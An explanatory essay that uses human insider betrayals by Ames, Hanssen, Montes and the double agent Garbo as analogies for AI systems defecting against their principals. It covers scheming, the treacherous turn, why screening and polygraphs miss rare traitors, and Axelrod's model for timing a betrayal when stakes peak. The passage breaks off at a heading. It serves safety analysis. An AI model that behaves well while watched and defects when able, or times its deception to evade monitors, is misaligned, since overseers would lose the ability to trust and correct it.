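# Human insider threats and coups by trusted officials as analogies for AI defection

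## Betrayal by trusted insiders, and why AI is compared with it

An *insider* is a person or system that an institution has given legitimate access to things it values, such as secrets, money, machinery or weapons. *Insider risk* is the risk of harm from trusting insiders with that access. For example, Terry Childs, principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, used his administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny the city control over parts of it. Spies, guards, regents and generals have also used their access against the institutions that gave it to them. AI systems now hold some of the same access, so some researchers study past betrayals by people for hints about what AI might do.

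*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, listed the access that the United States government had given AI models, much of it within about six months. Models were running on classified military networks. The Department of War's platform GenAI.mil had over 1.3 million users, and the AI agents that staff built on it (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues concluded that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. Their evidence shows that models have this access, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since they also grant that misbehaviour in an adversarial test need not carry over to real use.

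### The terms

People use "insider" in two senses. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), the security scholar Paul Martin and the AI researcher Sarah Mercer use it only for someone who betrays trust. Britain's personnel security authority used a similar definition until 2023, when it adopted one that covers anyone with access, loyal or not. The broad sense is better for comparing cases because it leaves open whether a given insider will ever do harm.

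Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates a task or power the *principal*, and the party that acts on its behalf the *agent*. A president is the principal of the commander of his guard, and a company is the principal of the AI system that manages its servers. *Defection* is an agent's deliberate use of delegated access or power against its principal, as when an intelligence officer sells his agency's files. American government definitions of insider risk also cover carelessness, such as leaving the files on a train, but defection does not include it. A *coup* is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, often officers, to seize its executive power. In Niger in July 2023, for example, soldiers of the presidential guard detained the president they were supposed to protect.

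In AI, *misalignment* is a difference between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended. For example, engineers might ask for software that will make a website faster, and the AI system might write software that falsifies the loading times. Misalignment need not be concealed, but *scheming* is an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals while it appears to comply. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, retells an illustration by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only an interview or a work trial and no references. Some applicants want to help. Others want to keep the child happy in the short run, even if that harms the child later. The schemers want the money, so they have reason to interview well. A schemer who works faithfully until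 he controls the accounts and then empties them has made a *treacherous turn*, in which an agent behaves well while it is weak and defects once it expects to succeed.

These definitions do not require an AI system to have an inner life. A system that behaves differently when it is observed poses the same practical problem whether or not it is conscious. Martin and Mercer would still object to some of the vocabulary. They wrote in early 2025 that language models have no deceitful intent because they lack self-awareness in the human sense.

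### How access grows

People mostly gain great access in small steps. A new employee does minor work without incident, so her manager gives her something more important, and a clean record there earns her the next promotion. Some access builds up without anyone deciding to grant it. Martin and Mercer describe what security staff call privilege creep, in which people change posts but keep their old access rights because no one cancels them. An insider who has already turned can also speed up the process, as Edward Snowden did when he exploited and then widened his access to American government computer systems.

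AI systems tend to start with more access than human insiders. Organisations deploy them because they can process far more material than a person can, and this work requires wide access. Martin and Mercer add that an AI insider might gain even more by persuading a systems manager that it needs the access to do its work.

Each of these steps can be sensible, since a good record is some evidence of trustworthiness, but the stakes rise along with the trust. In an example with invented numbers, each clean year halves the chance that an employee will betray her employer and also earns her a promotion, and each promotion multiplies the damage a betrayal would do by ten. The expected damage (the chance of betrayal times the damage it would do) then rises fivefold a year, even though her manager is right to trust her more each time. A good record can also make supervisors less vigilant. Martin and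 Mercer point out that people may over-trust a language model that is nearly always accurate, and so miss one very damaging falsehood.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), makes the same point about power. An AI system can more easily sabotage a laboratory's computer security if it already does most of the security work, and AI systems can more easily coerce people if they already run the army and the police. He arranges possible losses of control along a spectrum. At one end, an AI system tightly confined in a laboratory breaks out and takes everything for itself. At the other, people have handed over nearly all the power before anything goes wrong. Human spies and generals belong well towards the second end, so their cases are of little use for understanding the first.

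A trusted insider can turn without a sudden jump in ability. A general is no cleverer on the morning of a coup than he was a month earlier, and the only change may be his command. This matters because people often treat smooth progress in AI as an answer to the worry about defection. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote that if progress is continuous there will be "more than one shot at the goal", a line that *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives an everyday counterexample. Watching how someone handles ten dollars will not tell you whether to trust them with a billion, even if they are hardly any smarter by then, because they can work out when stealing is worth it.

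### The treacherous turn and the King Lear problem

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "treacherous turn" with a story about a run of encouraging safety results. Early self-driving vehicles and military robots make tragic mistakes. Better systems make fewer, and the public naturally concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a far more general system, tests it in isolation, and finds that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. Because of these results, the group releases it, and it turns on them. The observations were all accurate, but the trend stopped holding once the system was strong enough to win.

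Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI system that doesn't care about its own survival might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who took it apart would put more trust in a successor with similar goals. There might also be no plot at first. His example is a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by being useful and pleasant. Then it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal stays the same throughout, and for most of that time there is no hidden plan to find.

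Karnofsky's "King Lear problem" describes betrayal from the viewpoint of the person deciding whom to trust. Shakespeare's Lear asks his daughters how much they love him just before he divides his kingdom, and two of them flatter him. Once he has given them his power, they show him their contempt. Developers are in Lear's position while they can still modify an AI system or shut it down. They would like to know how it will behave when they can't, but there is no clean way to test this.

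Karnofsky distinguishes the King Lear problem, in which the agent may really be behaving well for as long as someone else is in charge, from what he calls the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while hiding his doping. Armstrong was breaking the rules all along, so a good enough investigation could have caught him at any time. Human insiders include both kinds. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after joining their organisation, so even a perfect interview on the first day might have found nothing on many of them.

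How much a spotless record shows about an agent's loyalty depends on how often schemers slip while they can still be punished. Suppose an employer thinks that one agent in ten is a schemer, and watches an agent on a hundred occasions when a schemer might slip but a loyal agent never would. If a schemer has an independent 5 per cent chance of visibly slipping each time, the chance that a schemer keeps a spotless record is only 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the hundredth power), and the probability that an agent with such a record is a schemer falls to about one in 1,500. But if schemers never slip while anyone can still punish them, both kinds of agent produce the same record, and the employer's estimate stays at one in ten however many occasions the employer watches.

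Machines can show this pattern without intentions of their own. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests; on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. The intent in that case was the company's. Karnofsky guesses that independent tests under road conditions helped to expose the cheating. He notes that nobody can safely run an equivalent test on an agent with a real chance to seize control.

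### Can smaller grants of power serve as tests?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that trials without real power are a poor guide to how someone would act with it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they imagine someone who is considering a co-worker, Bob, for dictator of the country and first makes him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still have beaten him up and refused him the job, and he had no option like sending the army to intimidate parliament. Researchers could try to fool an AI system into believing it had such an option, but they would then be testing a system that was dim enough to be fooled and had only fake weapons.

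The computer scientist Boaz Barak changed Bob's story in the discussion under his *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He argued that real AI systems get real jobs in sequence, starting with an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's. Bob might one day be the actual mayor of a town, and later govern a province. There would also be many Bobs, generation after generation, and the final betrayal would come as a surprise only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly while still failing at plenty of other tasks. Barak finds that very unlikely. He expects increasingly large failures along the way, and says that if people explain them all away, humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all".

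This is a good reply to the mock-dictator example, because a real mayor faces real temptations. It is weaker against an agent that waits patiently. Yudkowsky answered that even if failures progress continuously from ones people can learn from to ones that kill them, people must still generalise from the first kind to the second. Another participant supposed that schemers above some level of ability can reliably lie in wait, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers below the first level, who are bad at hiding and may differ from the rest in other ways too. Barak answered that dispositions probably don't work like that. A tendency to act covertly should vary by degrees and show up in small matters, since few agents would want the whole world and nothing less.

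In terms of the arithmetic above, they disagree about the slip rate and whether it falls towards zero as agents become more capable. Carlsmith notes in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that people do sometimes get a hard thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in similar enough conditions where less is at stake. He adds that whether this works for AI depends a good deal on whether the systems are actively working against the attempt to learn about them. Testing agents with intermediate grants of power should therefore catch the impulsive, the clumsy and those with modest ambitions, but it will be least informative about an agent that understands what the test is for.

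### What an analogy can and cannot carry

A single human case is enough to show that something can happen. If one officer passed his agency's checks while selling its secrets, then passing such checks does not prove loyalty. Cases also suggest mechanisms, such as an agent who waits for a weak successor, or a guard that turns when its own position is in danger. Researchers can then look for equivalents in AI systems. Martin and Mercer defend this use of human cases with an example from biology, where scientists learned to distrust ascribing human traits to animals and then found that the right kind of comparison was a good source of hypotheses. They also say that similar behaviours can have different causes.

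Cases alone cannot show how probable betrayal is. That requires a *base rate*, meaning how common something is in a population before any test or warning sign is considered. A collection of famous betrayals is a very poor source for one because it leaves out the guards and generals who stayed loyal. Barak made this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book concentrates on reactors and spacecraft that failed and passes over the ones that worked. Such a collection also leaves out traitors who were never caught. Martin and Mercer observe that the most skilled insider threats may never be found, and that organisations treat the lack of detected cases as good news.

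Even a reliable rate of betrayal by humans would not apply directly to AI. Carlsmith notes that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of others, and he asks how much of our comfort rests on people's good motives and how much on constraints like this. If many officers stay loyal only because their troops would not follow them in a coup, we cannot use the rarity of coups to predict the behavior of agents that need no troops, or whose troops are copies of themselves.

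Writers who use historical analogies can also usually choose which side to focus on. Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 as an example of a problem that allows only one attempt, and a reader of his essay replied that the same campaign was Germany's only attempt, and it worked. Another commenter thought the essay had shown that such problems can be very hard, but not how much of what people learn from weaker AI systems will carry over to stronger ones. Analogies with spies and coups leave the same question open.

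### Five questions

Cases as unlike as a Soviet mole, a medieval regent and a presidential guard become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

1. *How did the insider earn trust?* A record of real service, a family tie and a reputation for having no ambition are different kinds of evidence, and they fail in different ways.
2. *When did the disloyalty form?* Screening at the door can catch only what is already there. If loyalty gave way later, the useful question is what changed.
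3. *What set the moment of betrayal?* Some insiders act on impulse or from need. Others wait, as the double agent Garbo did until D-Day, for the one occasion when their credit will buy the most.
4. *What signs were visible?* The test is what colleagues and superiors could have seen at the time, and how many loyal people would have shown the same signs.
5. *What exposed or stopped it?* Sometimes it was a routine check and sometimes an informer, or other armed men who refused to join. At the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium, where someone sabotaged the turbine in 2014, investigators never identified the culprit.

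## Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen: spies inside counterintelligence

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and thwarting foreign spies. Aldrich Ames did this work for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Robert Hanssen for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and both sold secrets to Moscow while doing it. Ames spied for almost nine years, and Hanssen on and off for more than twenty. Their jobs gave them the names of Soviet officials who were secretly helping the United States. Like Kim Philby in British intelligence a generation earlier, they could also watch their own side look for traitors.

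### Ames at the CIA

Ames's father worked at the CIA, and in 1957, while still at high school, Ames took a summer job there marking classified files. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes an uneven career after that. He became an operations officer, whose job is to recruit and run foreign sources, but he was bad at recruiting. After his first posting, in Ankara, his superiors thought he should stay at headquarters. He did much better in New York between 1976 and 1981, where he handled two important Soviet sources and won several promotions. Then he went to Mexico City, where he drank heavily and did little work outside the office. A supervisor who had known him in New York asked for him anyway, nobody in Mexico objected, and in September 1983 he became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations.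 The post gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

By his own account, he first thought of spying more than a year later, between December 1984 and February 1985. He was getting divorced and had agreed to take on about $46,000 in debts and payments to his wife. He also wanted to start a family with Rosario Casas Dupuy, a Colombian diplomat he had met in Mexico. His superiors already allowed him to meet Soviet embassy officials in Washington to assess them as possible sources. On 16 April 1985 he used this cover to walk into the embassy and leave a letter for the senior officer of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service. He asked for $50,000 and in exchange described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed the KGB was controlling them, so he reckoned he was selling the KGB something it already knew. He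 planned to do it only once.

The KGB paid Ames on 17 May. On 13 June he handed over five to seven pounds of documents that identified more than ten of the best Soviet sources the CIA and FBI had. Nobody had asked him for the documents or promised him more money. Ames had trouble explaining this afterwards. He said he had felt that he could never step back over the line he had crossed, and that he knew there was as much money as he could ever use. His smaller betrayal in April had also given him a practical reason, because Soviet officials who worked for the CIA were the people most likely to tell the agency about it.

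The KGB arrested the sources with surprising speed, and the Soviet authorities executed ten of those the CIA lost. Ames later admitted giving away more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases. He kept spying from Rome between 1986 and 1989 and then from several posts at headquarters, and received about $2.5 million.

### Hanssen at the FBI

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 after four years in the Chicago police. In 1979 he moved to a Soviet counterintelligence squad in New York, and eight months later he offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The main public account of his case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Its investigators found no single motive, listing low self-esteem, a lifelong fascination with espionage, money, and his confidence that he could get away with it. They also thought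 the flaws he brought to the FBI probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there.

Hanssen stopped spying in 1981, after his wife found him in the basement reading a message from the GRU. In October 1985 he started again, this time for the KGB, using the name Ramon Garcia and taking care never to reveal his identity. Over the next six years he gave the KGB thousands of pages of documents, including American strategies for nuclear war, and received at least $500,000 and three diamonds. He broke off contact in December 1991. Hanssen said he stopped out of guilt, but the investigators were sceptical, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new search for spies. He resumed spying in 1999, when he was short of money, and continued until his arrest.

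Most of Hanssen's access came through desk jobs. He was good with computers when few agents were, so the New York office put him in charge of its counterintelligence database. At headquarters he worked on the intelligence budget, which let him see into every part of the division, and then in the unit that analysed Soviet operations. He compromised dozens of human sources, and Moscow executed at least three of them. Ames had already named two of those executed, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, in June 1985, and Hanssen confirmed the information in October.

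### The signs that colleagues missed

Ames's spending was the clearest sign. He earned less than $70,000 a year, but he drove a Jaguar and in 1989 paid $540,000 in cash for a house. In Rome, colleagues talked openly about his spending, and one of them knew that he and his wife, Rosario, had monthly telephone bills of $5,000. Ames said that Rosario's family in Colombia was rich. In November 1989, a CIA employee who knew the couple well enough to doubt this reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator found no record of a mortgage on the house, and the Treasury Department found three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors assigned him to other leads.

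Some of this was negligence, but the same investigator had recently spent a year investigating another employee in the Soviet division who also spent far more than he earned. That money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance, and Ames gave nearly the same explanation. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá made limited inquiries and reported that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable, which seemed to settle the matter.

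Ames also passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. A polygraph records bodily reactions to questions, such as changes in breathing and sweating. In May 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He said he worried about such approaches because he worked on Soviet cases, and the examiner accepted this and passed him. In April 1991 he reacted to a question about concealed contacts with foreigners. The examiner called the test incomplete and wrote in his notes that Ames's money still bothered him, but four days later Ames passed with a different examiner. In a background investigation, one colleague had said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames were a spy. The report reached the security office on the day of the first 1991 test, too late for the examiner to use it. After Ames passed, the team looking for the spy became less suspicious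 of him, and that autumn it put his case on hold.

Other signs were harder to interpret. Ames left a briefcase of classified papers on the New York subway, drank until he passed out at official functions, and failed to report many of his meetings with Soviet officials. One of his subordinates in Rome searched the office database, concluded that he was leaving meetings out, and told no senior manager. In 31 years he never received an official reprimand. But drinking and carelessness were common around him. An investigator who reviewed 90 employees of another CIA office in 1988 complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that no one stood out.

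Hanssen lived more quietly than Ames. He had six children, went to mass every day and disliked communism, and his colleagues thought this was the opposite of how a spy would live. But they also saw him commit a long run of security breaches. He told a Soviet defector things the man should not have heard. Colleagues then informally tried to keep secrets from Hanssen, but nobody documented the incident. Around 1992 he broke into the computers of his colleagues and superiors, grew nervous, and reported it himself as a demonstration of weak security. His managers believed him. Later, technicians found that he had tried to install a password-breaking program on his FBI computer. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody pursued the matter.

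In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He took his worries to a supervisor in Chicago, who let the matter drop. The FBI had no procedure for passing on such reports and no office to collect them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen's breaches showed he was unfit to hold secrets, though not that he was a spy. This seems the right way to treat ambiguous signs, because a manager can take away a careless employee's access without first deciding whether he is a traitor.

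### How each search went wrong, and what ended it

By the end of 1985 the CIA knew it was losing its Soviet sources, but it had several explanations that didn't require a traitor still at work. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee, had fled that September after a KGB defector exposed him, and he accounted for some of the losses. In 1987 investigators spent months on a theory that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. The KGB added to the confusion by feeding the CIA stories of clumsy tradecraft. The speed of the arrests also misled the agency's spy-catchers, who assumed the KGB would never endanger a good source by using his information so quickly. Ames's handlers later told him that they regretted acting so quickly, and that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

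The investigation progressed after the two agencies formed a joint team in 1991. The team listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and chose 29 for closer scrutiny. It examined only Ames's finances, because he was the only one with unexplained money. In 1992 his bank records showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash that his salary could not explain. Many of the deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Before the team found this match, the money could have come from a rich family or from smuggling emeralds. The FBI took over in 1993, tapped his telephone, searched his rubbish, and found instructions from the KGB on his home computer. Agents arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow.

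The search for Hanssen went worse. After Ames's arrest the FBI knew that another spy remained. It decided early on that the spy worked for the CIA, settled on one CIA officer, and wrote a 70-page report for the Justice Department that presented him as the culprit and left out the serious doubts of several senior FBI managers. The department's Office of the Inspector General thought that the man had been a reasonable suspect at first, but investigators held his odd behaviour against him and gave no weight to their failure to find evidence. In all this time the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees. Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's computer system in 1999, found the suspect's name within a day, and decided to warn the Russians.

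Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, writes that the FBI identified Hanssen only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. The FBI reportedly paid about $7 million for this material, which included a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. It then used a promotion to bring him back to headquarters, where it could watch him, and arrested him on 18 February 2001 after he left a package for his handlers. He was two months from compulsory retirement, and without the source's evidence he might well have left with a clean record and a pension.

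Graves says source reporting helped lead investigators to Ames too, though in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's account, bank records were the main evidence that led to him.

Ana Montes left no such financial trail, because she spied for Cuba out of conviction and took almost no money. She was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and as Pistillo and colleagues note, she had access to the identities of American covert agents. Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined the agency. In 1996 a colleague reported her to a security officer on little more than a bad feeling. The officer interviewed her, learned nothing incriminating, and filed his notes. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he remembered her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. The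 colleague's suspicion could not have convicted anyone, but it was still on file when the FBI was looking for a suspect.

### What larger collections of cases show

The US Defense Department has been collecting cases of espionage by Americans since the 1980s. Its first study covered 117 people in 1992, and its second covered 150 in 2002. Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) raised the total to 173, and Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) raised it to 209. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 60 per cent volunteered and the rest were recruited. The volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy, as Ames did. This is risky because counterintelligence officers watch embassies, which may help explain why the authorities caught a quarter of the 67 before they had passed anything on.

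Money was the most common motive in every period, but it became less common after the 1980s. It was a motive for 41 per cent of those who started spying before 1980, 45 per cent of those who started in the 1980s and 28 per cent of those who started later. In the last group, 22 per cent acted from divided loyalties and 68 per cent received no payment. Part of this change may come from a broader definition of espionage. Prosecutors now treat breaches of export law and leaks to the press, which are seldom made for money, in a similar way to classic espionage, so handing national secrets to a foreign government made up only 78 per cent of the recent cases, compared with about 95 per cent of the earlier ones.

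The best-known British evidence on when insiders turn is a 2013 government study of some 120 insider acts in many kinds of organisation. *Understanding insider threats* (2015), a guide from NPSA, Britain's personnel security authority, draws on the study to warn employers about staff who join without malicious intent but whose loyalties later change. Ames fits this pattern, but Montes does not. Hanssen falls somewhere between, since he had the temperament before he joined and the opportunity only afterwards. The guide also lists warning signs, such as personal problems and declining performance, and failings by the employer, such as poor management and ineffective grievance procedures.

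These studies leave out people who haven't been caught, a group that included Hanssen until February 2001. Also, if investigators look for unexplained money, they will catch paid spies more often than unpaid ones, and the records will overstate how common money is as a motive.

### Why rare disloyalty defeats screening

After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests of staff. The FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives, meaning loyal employees who fail the test. Hanssen never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the FBI.

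A 2003 review by the US National Research Council illustrates the tradeoff in using polygraphs to find spies. In its hypothetical agency, 10 of the 10,000 employees are spies, and everyone takes a fairly accurate test. The agency has to choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure. If it sets the threshold low enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. Only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy, and the agency has to investigate them all. If it raises the threshold so that fewer loyal employees fail, about 40 people fail in total, including two spies, while the other eight spies pass and keep working there.

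The reason is that spies are rare, so a test has to be extraordinarily good before most of the people who fail it are spies. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. At the low threshold, 80 per cent of spies and about 16 per cent of loyal employees fail. Failing therefore raises the odds five-fold, to 5 to 999, which means about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the high threshold, 20 per cent of spies and only about 0.4 per cent of loyal employees fail. The odds rise fifty-fold, but still only about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy.

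The same test is more useful once investigators have narrowed the list of suspects by other means. Suppose exactly one of the 198 people who knew about the CIA's lost cases is a spy. Someone on that list who fails at the low threshold has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being the spy. On the list of 29, the chance is about 15 per cent, which would justify checking that person's bank account. This is one reason the FBI's poor control of documents did so much harm. When it lost Motorin and Martynov, it could not work out which of its employees had known about them, so it had no short list to start from.

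Repeating a polygraph test helps less than one might expect. If the errors were independent, a spy with a 20 per cent chance of passing one test would have only a 4 per cent chance of passing two. But Ames said that passing in 1986 had made him more confident and less anxious, which presumably made the next test easier. Like the polygraph, the other warning signs mostly flag loyal people, because heavy drinking, sloppy paperwork and a rich spouse are all more common than treason.

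Screening can still deter people. Ames said he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that a serious financial disclosure requirement would have deterred him most. Convicted spies have reasons to blame lax security, and Ames kept spying after his polygraph. But the two men's accounts agree, and Hanssen's behaviour partly supports his, since he deposited the KGB's cash in his own name a block from FBI headquarters.

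### When there is no paymaster

Ames's bank deposits and the Russian material on Hanssen existed because each man was dealing with someone else, who paid him and could keep records. Even Montes, who took almost nothing, had handlers in Cuban intelligence who knew her name. An AI system that acted against its principal for reasons of its own might have nobody like this. Graves observes that AI models do not betray their users for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Without a buyer there are no deposits to match with meetings, and no foreign officer can defect with the file. The evidence that ended both men's careers would be missing. (A model that a foreign government had tampered with would be a different case, because people in that government would know about it.)

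Hanssen made thousands of searches in the FBI's computer system that had nothing to do with his job, many of them for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only if someone had already made an allegation. An AI system's searches can leave the same kind of record, and investigators might have little other evidence.

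## Garbo: a double agent who waited for D-Day

Juan Pujol García served German intelligence for nearly three years before telling it his most important lie, whereas Ames gave away his most valuable secrets within two months of his first letter to the KGB. German officers in Madrid had recruited Pujol and believed he was running a spy network in Britain. He was actually working for MI5, Britain's Security Service, which gave him the codename Garbo. Although he was loyal to the British, from the German side he was a trusted insider who defected. The case is useful here because his good behaviour and his betrayal were part of the same plan.

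### How he won German trust

Pujol came out of the Spanish Civil War loathing Nazism. According to MI5's history of the case, *Agent GARBO*, he offered himself to British officials in Madrid and Lisbon three times in 1941, and they turned him away each time. So he approached German intelligence instead, posing as a fanatically pro-Nazi Spanish official about to travel to London. The Germans hesitated, then accepted him, taught him secret writing and told him to recruit agents in Britain.

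Garbo went to Lisbon and pretended to be in London. He wrote his reports using the Blue Guide to England, some reference books and a few magazines from a library. One report described men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, but the Germans didn't notice the mistake. In April 1942 the British finally brought him to London, where a Spanish-speaking MI5 officer, Tomás Harris, took charge of the case. By 1944 the two men had invented 27 sub-agents, among them a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each, and from August 1943 they sent nearly everything by radio.

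A double agent has to tell the enemy some true things, which is why the CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* calls such an agent "a condoned channel of communication with the enemy". MI5 limited the harm by controlling when true information arrived. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of Garbo's invented agents reported in a letter that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to reach the Germans too late to be useful. They replied to Garbo that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports had been "magnificent".

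A German officer would have had less reason to be pleased with the reports if he had judged them by what they allowed Germany to do rather than by whether they proved true. The Germans also did not check the reports through agents of their own. The official history of British intelligence, which MI5 cites, concludes that Garbo's network gave the Germans in Spain so much information that they made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain.

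Most known insiders turned only after joining, as Martin and Mercer reported, but Pujol was hostile to the Germans from the start. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, he already planned to become a British double agent when he offered the Germans his services. Until April 1942, the Germans could have exposed him by checking whether he was in London.

### The messages of June 1944

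In January 1944 the Germans told Garbo that they expected an invasion of Europe and were relying on him for news of it. He and the Germans in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages between then and D-Day, 6 June. The Allies planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further north, in the Pas de Calais. To support the story, they invented an army group of 11 divisions in Kent and Essex, supposedly under General George Patton.

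MI5 then let Garbo give the Germans another piece of true information. On 5 June he told Madrid to listen for an urgent message at 03:00 the next morning, when he would report that troops in Southampton had received their embarkation kit and seemed about to leave for France. The German operator missed the call. When the Germans realised what they had missed, they trusted Garbo more, and he complained bitterly about their negligence.

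On 9 June he sent the long message for which the British had been building his reputation, and asked Madrid to pass it urgently to the High Command. He reported that Patton's army group had not moved, so the Normandy landings had to be a diversion. A news report in The Local quotes him describing them as "a large scale diversionary operation" meant to draw in German reserves before the main assault.

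The Germans behaved as if they believed this. MI5 states that the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August, and that Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt overruled Erwin Rommel's proposal to send divisions from there to Normandy. According to HistoryNet, the 9 June message went straight to Hitler, who delayed the movement of reserves to the battle.

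It is harder to tell how much of this Garbo caused. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, the German command diverted 22 divisions to Calais because of his messages, but in MI5's account the Germans kept divisions there that were already in place. Hitler had already thought that the Pas de Calais was the likeliest landing place. Other British-run agents supported the same story, and English Heritage also credits Ultra, the intelligence the Allies obtained by reading enciphered German signals. Garbo probably helped to sustain an existing belief for weeks after the landings should have ended it, but nobody can say how many divisions would have moved without him.

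The Germans never found him out. On 29 July they told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. He went into hiding in September after a scare that someone was about to expose him, but reports kept going out in the name of his invented network.

### When to spend a reputation

MI5 could have used Garbo to mislead the Germans about something smaller in 1943. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Axelrod worked out when it is better to wait. He drew on a history of Britain's double agents by J. C. Masterman, who had chaired the committee that supervised them. Axelrod treated a double agent, a cracked code or a secret weapon as a resource for surprise. Using the resource usually risks revealing it, but those who save it may lose it before anything more important comes along.

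In his example a die sets the stakes, and it costs money to stay in the game while waiting for a good roll. A player who acts on every roll makes $7 on average. One who waits for a three or more makes $8.25, the best result available, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. Axelrod proved that the best rule in games of this type is a threshold: do nothing while the stakes are below it, and act as soon as they reach it. (In a broader class of games, where each period can depend on the one before, a simple threshold need not be best.)

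*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies a later version of the model to computer attacks and shows what changes the threshold. It defines Stealth as the probability that a resource survives if its owner uses it, and Persistence as the probability that it survives if the owner leaves it unused. If Persistence is only one in ten, the owner should use the resource at once, however low the stakes. Three things favour waiting: low Stealth, high Persistence, and stakes that are usually small but occasionally enormous.

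The third condition has a large effect. Suppose that a betrayal always exposes the agent, that an idle agent has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another year, and that a payoff next year is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now. By Axelrod and Iliev's formula, the best threshold is the third face of the die if the six faces are worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, but the fifth if they are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. D-Day was a very high roll, and the Germans still trusted Garbo. In 1985, by contrast, the KGB acted on Ames's information at once and arrested the CIA's sources, which put Ames in danger. The stakes were already high because those sources were still doing damage.

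These quantities are hard to measure in real cases, and Paulson and Griffin offer a rival model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* partly so that fewer of them are needed. Whatever the exact figures, the threshold rule implies that if an opponent saves its deceptions for important occasions, predictions about that opponent will keep coming true on unimportant ones. Axelrod therefore warned that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

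He also pointed to a remedy from treaty-making. Negotiators can sometimes divide an agreement into stages with roughly equal stakes, such as a phased troop withdrawal, so that cheating is never worth more than carrying on. This works when both sides gain from the agreement. An agent that gains nothing from service has no reason to hold back when the stakes are level, and Axelrod and Iliev found that with constant stakes the best policy is to use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible. For such an agent, level stakes would make the betrayal earlier and less damaging but wouldn't prevent it.

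### Why an enemy behaves like a friend

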